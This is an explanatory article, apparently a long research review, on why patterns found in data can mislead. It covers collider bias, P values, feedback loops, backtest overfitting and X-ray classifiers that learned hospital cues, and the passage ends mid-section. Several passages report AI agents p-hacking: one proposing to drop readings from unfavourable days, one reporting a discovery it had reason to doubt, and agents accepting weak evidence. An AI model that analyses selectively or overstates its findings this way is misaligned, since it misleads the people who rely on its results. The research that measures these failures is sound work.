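# Patterns in data and patterns in the world as a source of AI error

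## From a pattern in data to a claim about the world

Statistical and machine-learning systems find regularities in recorded data, and people use those regularities to draw conclusions about the world beyond the data. A conclusion can be false even when the regularity is real, in the sense that anyone who repeats the calculation will find it again. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give an example from early in the pandemic, when tests were scarce. In their simplified version of the UK up to late April 2020, the only people tested were frontline health workers, whatever their symptoms, and members of the public ill enough to need hospital. Because people with mild symptoms and other jobs were never tested, health workers would seem to get milder disease than everyone else, and an analyst might conclude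 that health work protects against severe COVID-19. The real relationship could easily be the reverse, since health workers are exposed to more virus. According to Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early COVID-19 studies did show this false protective effect.

It helps to lay out the steps between the world and the conclusion. The world here is all adults in the UK, in any occupation. A *recording process* is everything that decides what enters a dataset: who or what someone observes, with which instrument, and after which actions. In the resulting dataset an analyst or a model finds a *pattern*, a regularity that one can state more briefly than the data that show it. From the pattern someone then draws a *target claim*, a statement about the world. "Health workers have milder symptoms" is a correct description of the test results and may be false of UK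 adults. (Philosophers dispute whether the world settles which patterns are real, but both sides can agree that this one is in the dataset.)

The recording process also includes choices that look like mere definitions. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) look at a credit dataset from the US Federal Reserve. Its "default" variable, which sounds like a plain fact, covers anyone who was 90 days late on at least one account, or who had a new collection account or public record item in the period. If such a choice is poor, more data only makes a model better at predicting the flawed variable.

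### What the usual tests check

A significance test is a standard safeguard against flukes. It usually assumes that two recorded quantities have no connection, then calculates how often chance would then produce a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data. That frequency is the P value, and many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its P value is 0.05 or less.

Besides assuming no connection, the calculation makes assumptions about how researchers collected the data, analysed them, and chose which results to present, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small P value means the data would be unusual if all of these assumptions held, but it does not show which one failed. In the health-worker example, the P value could be tiny, and the faulty assumption would be that the people with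 test results were a random sample of adults. Even people with advanced statistical training commonly misread P values, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies. One frequent mistake is to treat the P value as the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Machine learning relies more on the *held-out test*, a check on data that the model did not learn from but that came through the same recording process. In symbols, if $f$ is the model, $\ell$ a measure of error, and $(x_i, y_i)$ the $n$ held-out records, the test computes

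$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

and uses it to estimate the error the model would make on average over an endless supply of such records. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give sufficient conditions for this step: the held-out records are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. The law of large numbers does the rest. But the distribution in question is the one that the recording process produces. Claims about other datasets, or about the task that a dataset stands for, need evidence of their own.

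A recording process can easily shift, even when people try to repeat it faithfully. In an experiment that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection procedure. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in collection.

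So both safeguards test whether a pattern would recur in more data from the same recording process, but not whether that process represents the world the target claim is about.

### Two traits and a filter

The gap shows up in a hypothetical population of 400 people. Half have trait A, half have trait B, and the traits are independent, so knowing whether someone has A doesn't help in guessing whether they have B. An archive records only people who have at least one of the traits.

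| | Has B | Lacks B | Share with B in the population | Share with B in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Lacks A | 100 | 100 (no records) | 50% | 100% |

Of the 300 people in the archive, 200 have A, and half of those have B. The other 100 lack A, and all of them have B, because the archive includes only people with A or B. B therefore occurs in 50% of the recorded cases with A and 100% of those without it, an association that does not exist in the population.

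A standard significance test on these 300 records gives a P value far below one in a billion. If the population were four million, the archive would hold three million records with the same percentages, and the P value would be even smaller. A held-out test also confirms the pattern. If an analyst trains a model on 200 of the records and holds back 100, about 33 of the held-out records will lack A, and the rule "no A, therefore B" will be correct for all of them. But among people in the population who lack A, the rule is correct half the time.

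The error can't be detected from the archive's records alone. If a population consisted of 300 people who each had at least one trait, an archive of everybody in it would contain exactly the same 300 records, and the association would be true of that population. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the records were selected.

Statisticians call this effect collider bias, or Berkson's paradox. A collider is something that two other things influence, here the fact of being on record. The effect appears whenever an analyst looks only at cases that share the collider. For example, two unrelated diseases can seem to exclude each other among hospital patients, because either one is enough to put a person in hospital.

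Surveying more people narrows the margin of error but does not correct the bias of an unrepresentative sample. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller one, which was more carefully designed, had a median of 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

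A pattern caused by selection can sometimes be detected because it changes when the selection changes. Griffith and colleagues describe a study of blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors that used data from a UK symptom-tracking app. People who took the drugs were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection based on symptoms. In an earlier, smaller extract of the data, the odds ratio was above four, while among app users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective. The simplest explanation for these differences is that each subset was selected differently, and the original researchers found that non-random sampling was enough to account for the association.

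A pattern produced by selection can still be useful. A model that predicts positive tests among people tested in London may do well among people tested in the North East of England, provided the same kinds of people get tests in both places. It will do worse at predicting infection in the whole population. Both uses rely on the same pattern but make different claims about the world.

### Where misleading patterns come from

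Chance is the most familiar source. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a sample in which air quality happens to follow the phases of the moon, a link that disappears in a new sample. Significance tests and held-out tests deal well with this kind of error, at least when nobody has used the test data to decide which pattern to look for.

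The second source is collection, as in the archive above. A third is action on the people or things in the records. Glymour compares two of the three kidney stone treatments in a 1986 study, open surgery and a newer, less aggressive procedure called PCNL. PCNL succeeded more often overall (82.6% against 78.0%), but open surgery did better on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Doctors had tended to choose PCNL for small stones, which are easier to clear: 270 of the 350 PCNL patients had small stones, but only 87 of the 350 surgical patients did. The overall success rates are counted correctly, but they partly reflect which patients doctors chose for each treatment. Adding more patients whose treatments were chosen in the same way would give the same misleading comparison.

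Finally, the pattern may come from the model's own output. If a bank charges a higher interest rate because a model predicts default, and the rate pushes the borrower into default, the bank's records will contain a default that the prediction helped cause.

In all four situations the pattern is in the data. In a fifth kind of failure, a model reports a pattern that the data do not contain, as when a language model reads a table of sales and describes a rise that is not there. Bell and Wang give a human example, the illusory correlation between the full moon and psychiatric cases. Going back to the data and repeating the calculation corrects this fifth failure but not the other four, because in those cases the calculation will give the same result.

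### Predicting and intervening

Even a faithful record of a whole population can mislead someone who wants to change something. Hardt and Recht show this with an invented population in which half the people exercise. Exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease, and among people who do not exercise, each condition occurs independently with probability 1/3. The overall probability of heart disease is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but among overweight people it is 1/3, because none of them exercise. Body weight therefore helps predict heart disease, and doctors could use it to find people at risk.

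An *intervention* is a deliberate change made to see what follows from it. If an intervention made everyone overweight without changing their exercise habits, the rate of heart disease would remain 1/6. Losing weight would not help either, because weight does not affect the heart in this population. The probability of heart disease among people who *are* overweight differs from the probability among people who have been *made* overweight, because exercise affects both weight and heart disease.

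A pattern can be stable and useful without a direct causal link. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide and the brightness of the night vary together because the moon governs both. One could predict the tide from the light fairly well, but lighting a lamp would not raise the tide. Successful prediction, even on held-out data, therefore does not establish what would happen if people acted on the pattern. Experiments can establish this, above all randomised ones, because random assignment breaks the link between the action and everything that usually goes with it. Hardt and Recht argue that without an experiment, causal conclusions always need assumptions that cannot be verified from the data alone.

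### Feedback loops and self-referential data

A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's outputs affect the data it later learns from or is judged by. This can happen once people act on the model's predictions. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types by the part of the decision process that the output affects. Three broader types are enough to show where the errors come from. A model can determine what people observe, change what happens, or generate the data itself.

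In lending, a model's predictions can affect which outcomes people observe. A bank learns about repayment only from the people who got a loan. If its model wrongly rates some applicants as bad risks and the bank turns them away, it gets no repayment data from them that could correct the mistake. This can also happen without anyone being refused. Pagan and colleagues mention speech recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them. The company then receives recordings only from native speakers, which may make the next version even worse for non-native speakers.

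In other loops, the model changes the outcome it predicts. The interest rate that causes a default is a self-fulfilling prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe alongside it a self-negating prediction, in which a hospital model flags a patient as likely to return, the staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. A model later trained on such records could come to rate these patients as safe, though they are safe only while the extra care continues. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a job centre in Bavaria that gives training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. It finds a trade-off: the more people the centre assigns on the model's advice, the harder it becomes to learn reliably about the population from the resulting data.

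Economists knew of this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because an influential forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can come true even after it is published. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will match the outcome it brings about. However, the accuracy of such a forecast is not evidence of what would have happened without it.

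The most direct loop occurs when developers repeatedly train a generative model on the text or images it produces, which can make its output drift away from the original human-made data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a version in which people choose which outputs to keep for training. The outputs also shape those people's tastes, so their choices are not an independent check.

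*Self-referential data* are data that partly record a model's own earlier outputs or their effects. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the average recorded outcome as a sum:

$$\text{outcome} = \text{stable signal} + \beta \times \text{the model's current prediction}$$

The stable signal is the part that does not depend on the model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. His example is a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, so visitors watch them for longer. Suppose a video's own quality accounts for 4 minutes of viewing and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the model first predicts 20 minutes, the platform records 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14. A model retrained on that record predicts 14, and further rounds of retraining give 11, then 9.5, approaching 8. The error, measured as the distance from 8, halves each round. The fraction of the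 error that remains after each round is the loop's *gain*. The error shrinks toward zero if the gain is below one and grows if it is above one.

At 8 minutes the prediction matches the records exactly, but half of it comes from the model's own influence. A video of the same quality with a $\beta$ of 0.75 would settle at 16 minutes, so the model would rank it far above this one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers, because data collected there never contradict the model. Hardt shows that two successive rounds of retraining are enough to recover both $\beta$ and the signal, if neither changes in the meantime. In the example, the prediction fell by 6 and then by 3, so $\beta$ = 3/6 = 0.5, and the signal is 14 − 0.5 × 20 = 4 minutes. Once the predictions have stopped moving, this calculation is no longer possible, and a held-out test on fresh viewing records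 would only confirm the 8. The platform would then have to intervene to find the 4 minutes, for instance by varying the video's prominence at random.

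## AI analysts and trading models that search past data

Companies and researchers now hand much of the search for patterns to language models. Many work as *agents*, which write and run code and use the results to choose their next step. The simplest mistake such a system can make is to report a pattern that isn't in the data. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, using 724 series of whole numbers. (*Idola tribus* is Francis Bacon's term for the human habit of seeing more order in the world than there is.) Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, and 100 consisted of random numbers between 1 and 99, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49.

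Five language models, four of them from April 2025, saw the first five numbers of each series and had to explain the regularity in one sentence. One of them, OpenAI's o3, then judged all the explanations. For a random series, an answer succeeded if it gave a rule that fitted the numbers or if it called the series random. (Some formula will pass through any five numbers, but a formula with five adjustable coefficients is no shorter than the numbers themselves, so it does not amount to a pattern.)

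All five models explained every series that rose by a constant amount. On the random series, success rates averaged 26.8% and ranged from 0% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3. The series with one wrong number were nearly as hard, with averages between 34% and 42%.

Part of the problem was the question, which assumed that the series followed a rule. When the researchers added that the model could answer "random", average success on the random series rose to 78%. GPT-4.1 rose from 8% to 83%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 30%. As the judge, o3 rejected 48 of the 100 answers it had given for random series, which suggests that it could often have caught its own errors. Its verdicts are not a perfect measure of correctness, but checking a proposed rule against five numbers takes little work.

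*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with people on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another, with the same share of good deeds in each (18 of 26 and 9 of 13). When asked to pick a teammate, people chose from the smaller group 46% of the time, close to an even split, while the models did so 15% of the time on average. In a similar choice between two companies to invest in, the figures were 40% for people and 31% for the models. In a third task, participants rated how strongly the events in two ambiguous stories were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37.

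Preferring the larger group is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who at first expects half of any group's deeds to be good will be slightly more impressed by 18 out of 26 than by 9 out of 13, and a forced choice can turn that slight difference into the same answer every time. The preference is harder to excuse in a follow-up test, where Mai and colleagues lowered the larger group's share of good deeds to 16 of 24, below the smaller group's 9 of 13, and made a similar change for the companies. Four models took both versions, and in seven of the eight results they still favoured the larger group or company. When the two sides had equally many statements, the models usually picked the one with the better record, so they could use proportions, but the amount of text often had more influence on their choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average bias, but it remained above the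 human level.

### Many tests on the same data

A recount exposes the errors in those experiments, but it cannot show that a pattern in the sample arose by chance. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built on GPT-5.4 that had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. A few extreme data points produced a highly significant slope in a linear regression. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship. The agent noticed the extreme points, ran the linear regression anyway and reported a discovery.

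Even when every test suits its data, running many of them creates false discoveries. A test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing when there is nothing to find. For 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If there is no real effect, fourteen independent tests at the 5% significance level have a more than 50% chance of producing at least one false positive. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a migraine drug that shows no overall effect in a trial. An analyst keeps dividing the patients by age and sex until one subgroup shows a significant benefit. The calculation for that subgroup may be correct, but its P value does not account for the subgroups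 the analyst tried and dropped.

The time each analysis took used to limit this kind of search. Agents remove most of that limit, and some suggest the search themselves. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent helping a company run product experiments recommended questionable steps in a number of sessions, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for requests and proposals of this kind. A reader of the final result may have no way to notice such steps. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents make selective analysis easier to do and harder to detect. In its experiments, agents given different personas explored different sets of analyses.

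A study by He and colleagues measured how much searching through analyses distorts results when nobody has a stake in the answer. The researchers took real records from four databases, covering Formula 1 drivers, online advertisements, books on Amazon and users of a beer-rating site, and assigned an imaginary treatment by coin toss. The treatment did nothing, so every significant effect was false. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. In each one, a model had ten rounds to change how the analysis adjusted for each unit's earlier history, such as a book's past sales. It saw the estimated effect and P value each time, then chose which analysis to report.

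When the models searched the complete data in this way, between 9.6% and 12.5% of their reported results were false positives, depending on the model, compared with the 5% the test is designed to allow. Ten independent tests would have given 40%. The models' rate was probably lower because the ten analyses differed only in their adjustments, so they tended to agree.

In the other version of the experiment, the data arrived in ten batches, and the model had to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. It could then use those results to improve its analysis of the next batch. The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. That is still above 5%, but the search does not seem to be the cause, because the models' first analyses, chosen before they had seen any results, had an average false positive rate of 7.5%.

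Choosing the analysis before seeing the results guards against error because coin tosses never divide people perfectly. If the treated group happens to contain more heavy buyers, some analyses will make this accident look like an effect of the treatment, and others will largely remove it. An analyst who has seen the results can pick one that makes it look like an effect. If the analyst fixed the analysis beforehand, accidents in the new batch are as likely to push the estimate up as down, and they tend to cancel over many batches. Using a finished batch to improve the analysis does no harm, since the analyst will apply the improved version to a new batch with its own coin tosses.

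He and colleagues also checked that the order was responsible for the lower false-positive rate, rather than a difference in the analyses the models proposed. They ran all the analyses from the batch version on the complete data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

An older remedy is to search one part of the data and estimate the effect in the rest, but this leaves less data for the estimate. In experiments with a real effect, setting aside three of the ten batches for the search made the final estimates less precise than making no adjustment. The batch-by-batch method used every batch in the result, which made the estimates more precise, with margins of error 13% to 17% narrower.

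The problem can be much worse when agents have more freedom. In the simulations of *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents reported a P value below 0.05 for nearly every analysis. Replaying the agent's search many times and computing a new P value from the replays brought the false positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.9%. This correction requires a search that can be replayed, so it can't be used when a researcher tried analyses informally and only partly remembers them.

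The usual protection against choosing an analysis for its results is *preregistration*, publishing the plan of analysis before collecting data. It is less effective when researchers use a language model to take measurements, such as labeling texts, because the model is already available and they can try one prompt after another before registering the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, so that the plan again comes before the data.

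An agent that produces false positives could still be useful if it found more real effects than a conventional test. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) examined this with 350 simulated samples of investment returns, each with at most one real predictor. When there was no real predictor, all four agents reported finding one more often than a conventional test did. After the researchers set the conventional test to the same false-positive rate as the agents, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better at finding real predictors, and the fourth agent found fewer. Adding one sentence that specified a 5% significance level made the commercial agents report fewer predictors, both false and true. They had been accepting weaker evidence, and were not especially good at telling real predictors from chance patterns.

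### The best of many worthless strategies

Traders face the same problem when they choose a strategy by *backtest*, a test of a trading or forecasting rule on past data. If 100 strategies each buy or sell a share-index fund every morning by coin toss, none can be expected to make money. But if yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, luck will typically raise or lower a strategy's average return over ten years by about 15%/√10, or 4.7 percentage points a year. The luckiest of the 100 will have gained much more than that.

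Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated searches of this kind 1,000 times for each number of strategies. The score in the table is the absolute value of a strategy's average return divided by its standard error. The sign is ignored because a trader can reverse a strategy that steadily loses money. A score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

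| Strategies tried | Average score of the best one | Its average score on later data | Searches in which the best one looks significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

In the coin-toss example, a score of 2.79 means that the best of 100 worthless strategies appears to earn 2.79 × 4.7, or about 13% a year. On later data, the winner scores about 0.8, the same as a single worthless strategy scores by luck, and is as likely to lose money as to make it.

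The best score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Much of the inflation therefore comes from the first few dozen attempts, and a researcher who tries 50 ideas is not much safer than one who tries 1,000. Near-copies of a strategy barely raise the best score. When Nikolopoulos tested 500 strategies that were really ten strategies with many duplicates each, the best score averaged 1.90, the same as for ten. But strong correlation between results can hide how likely a search is to produce a false winner. He also tuned a standard machine-learning method on pure noise, trying 400 combinations of settings in each search. The results were so strongly correlated that they seemed equivalent to about three independent attempts, which should give a significant winner 14% of the time, but 88% of the searches produced one.

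Testing a strategy on later data catches this kind of error, provided that the later data was not used to choose the strategy. It may not catch *leakage*, in which a backtest uses information that a trader could not have had at the time. A common form is to include only companies that still exist at the end of the period, so the strategy never buys a share that goes to zero. Another is to rescale each day's figures by an average over the whole period, which includes later days.

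Leakage and selection make each other worse. If 5 of 100 worthless strategies draw on a leaked quantity that adds 2 points to their scores, a search for the highest score will choose one of those 5 about 70% of the time. If the later data contain the same leak, for instance because they also leave out failed companies, the chosen strategy will keep its false advantage. Someone may then invent an economic explanation for the profit. Nikolopoulos calls this sequence of leakage, selection and mistaken explanation a cascade.

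He proposes running the whole procedure, including data preparation and tuning, on simulated markets that contain nothing to predict. If the procedure still finds a profit there, its profits on real data mean little. A strict test also misses weak signals. When a real signal was faint and rarely active, the simulated workflow detected it only 4.8% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms.

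The size of the problem in real markets varies. In one of Nikolopoulos's three applications, a neural network that traded an S&P 500 fund showed no evidence of skill on later data. It traded more often in turbulent periods, even on simulated data with no predictable returns. The other two applications did not show the faults he was looking for. A portfolio strategy remained profitable after he allowed for three well-known sources of risk. Forecasts of market volatility scored almost the same whether or not validation kept the data in time order, explaining 21.2% and 21.1% of the variation.

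### Market history inside the model

A language model's training text can leak future information into a backtest, even after future prices are removed from the test data. For example, a model trained on 2023 news reports that Nvidia's shares soared that year can "forecast" the rise when tested on data from 2022.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training text ends. Telling the models to ignore events after a given date did not prevent this, and neither did masking identifying details. They mainly argue that once a model has seen the outcome, a correct forecast could come from either skill or memory, and the forecast alone cannot show which. This would be true even if recall were less exact. They also point out that failing to elicit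 a memory does not rule out memorisation, because a test can only show the minimum amount a model has memorised.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in one period before that cutoff, the middle six months of 2021, and one after it, the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

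Comparing two periods cannot rule out other explanations, because markets that rise by the same amount can still differ in many ways. Li and colleagues therefore added more direct tests. GPT-4o and two other models scored between 85% and 93% on questions about past prices, trends and market reactions. When the researchers altered the news, prices and company figures that the agents received, between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent that responded mainly to its inputs should have changed its predictions more often, although an agent that recommended buying most of the time would also have kept most of its predictions.

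Inflation forecasts show a similar gap. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were comparable to existing benchmarks when prompts asked it to imagine it was an earlier date. But its forecasts of inflation that had not yet happened were largely inaccurate and out of date.

Still, a model that can recall the past does not always use that knowledge. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-6-luna monthly snapshots of economic data with the dates removed. The model still named the exact month in 81% of its answers and came within a month for 99% of the 147 months. But when it misremembered a consumer-confidence figure, its forecasts showed no trace of the wrong figure. Among the months with the largest changes, a forecasting system built on the model beat a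 simple no-change forecast by 1.63 points when the model could not recall the figure, and by only 0.17 points when it could. If the system's success came from memory, one would expect a larger advantage when the model could recall the figure.

Measuring a model's memory also requires the right baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. They compared the results with those of models trained only on text from before that date, which could not contain the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these comparison models scored as high as 0.64, because general knowledge about a period gives some information. An auditor who used 0.5 as the baseline would have mistaken this for memory. Most modern models scored higher than the comparison models, which is evidence that they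 did remember the answers.

Researchers can also use models with a strict training cutoff to measure how much of an apparent trading signal comes from knowledge of the future. *DatedGPT* (2026) scores news headlines twice, once with a model trained only on text from before the year of the headline and once with a later model, then tests whether the difference in scores helps to predict returns. Both models read the same headlines, so if the difference does predict returns, that suggests the later model is using information from after the earlier model's cutoff. The study found that such knowledge inflates performance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses a more direct method, a preregistered test on news published after the models' release, which none of them could have read in training.

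### Patterns that have stopped holding

When a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet, it can't be remembering the outcome, but the pattern it relies on may have ended, even if that pattern was real and not due to chance. Sometimes traders exploit a pattern until it disappears. In other cases, whatever produced the pattern has stopped.

FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives three examples from agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025, and an agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year. The next amendment came in March 2026. The earlier amendments had been building up to the September package, a comprehensive overhaul timed to an October deadline. The agent mentioned both the package and the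 deadline in its notes, but set them aside because a pause of several months would contradict "established patterns".

In the second example, the Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and an agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of 2025. The fall reflected panic before an election six days away. The peso rose about 10% the day after the vote and ended the year down about 5%. In the third example, an agent gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. But turnout in the 2025 primary had already matched that of recent general elections, and 2.2 million people voted in the general election.

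FutureSearch picked out these cases while looking through failures, so they do not show how often agents make the mistake. Even a well-calibrated forecaster gets one in 20 of its 95% forecasts wrong. The sanctions case is instructive because of the agent's reasoning. The agent had the information it needed to see why the amendments had been so regular, but it discounted that information because they had been so regular, so counting more past amendments would only have made it more confident.

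*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that an agent analysing a fixed dataset can't check its answers the way an agent writing software can. The software agent can run its program and see whether it works, so each attempt rules out some wrong answers. Without new measurements, the agent analysing data can change the sample, the adjustments or the statistical model, but each change may produce another plausible account of the same records.

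In one demonstration, two AI agents analyzed the same US health survey data on vitamin D and depression. One had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, the other to find no connection, and both had to use defensible methods. Both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D in the blood, with a P value of 0.0006. The second reported no significant connection, with a P value of 0.855.

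The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's margin of error runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's method was too imprecise to detect an association that small. Further analysis can therefore still be useful, because it can show that two results are compatible or that an outlier produced a false slope. Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort trying to refute a claim before anyone publishes it.

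Even if the first agent's association survived every such attempt, it would not show that vitamin D itself changes mood. People with more vitamin D in their blood may also spend more time outdoors or be healthier to begin with, and a survey that did not record these things properly cannot separate their effects from the vitamin's. Testing whether vitamin D changes mood would require randomly giving some people the vitamin and others a placebo, then measuring their symptoms.

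## X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

The agents that analysed vitamin D and depression worked with named columns, so a reader could at least ask what the survey had left out. An image classifier works from pixels, and even its developers may not know which parts of a picture its answers depend on. It may rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in one dataset but isn't part of what the developers want the model to recognise. Two studies of chest X-rays, from 2018 and 2020, traced such cues in unusual detail. The classifiers are long out of date, but data is still collected in the ways that misled them.

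### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Differences between the patients probably explain part of this gap. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling method also contributed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

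The researchers trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, then tested each version on held-out images. Each score below is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
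|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They also scored lower on the Indiana data than at the hospital where they were trained, but that data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so chance could explain the lower Indiana scores.

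The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but on patients from either hospital alone it did no better than a network trained only there. The extra accuracy came from telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If someone draws one image of each kind at random, the one with pneumonia will be from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time. A rule that rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right. It gets half of the 25% of pairs from the same hospital right by chance and the remaining 2% wrong, which gives a score of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which ignores the patient's lungs, and it scored 0.861.

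A network that the researchers trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heat maps of the regions that most affected its output highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings, image processing and file compression could all leave traces that identify the hospital.

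The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient images from emergency department images with no mistakes in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the scanner could help predict pneumonia.

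Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue by varying how well it predicted the disease. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The network appeared to detect pneumonia better when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. The size of the decline there is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases.

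### COVID-19 and the corners of the picture

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of people with COVID-19, and many combined them with older collections of X-rays from people without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images were 408 X-rays from online sources, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. Their negative images came from the same NIH hospital that Zech's team had used. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

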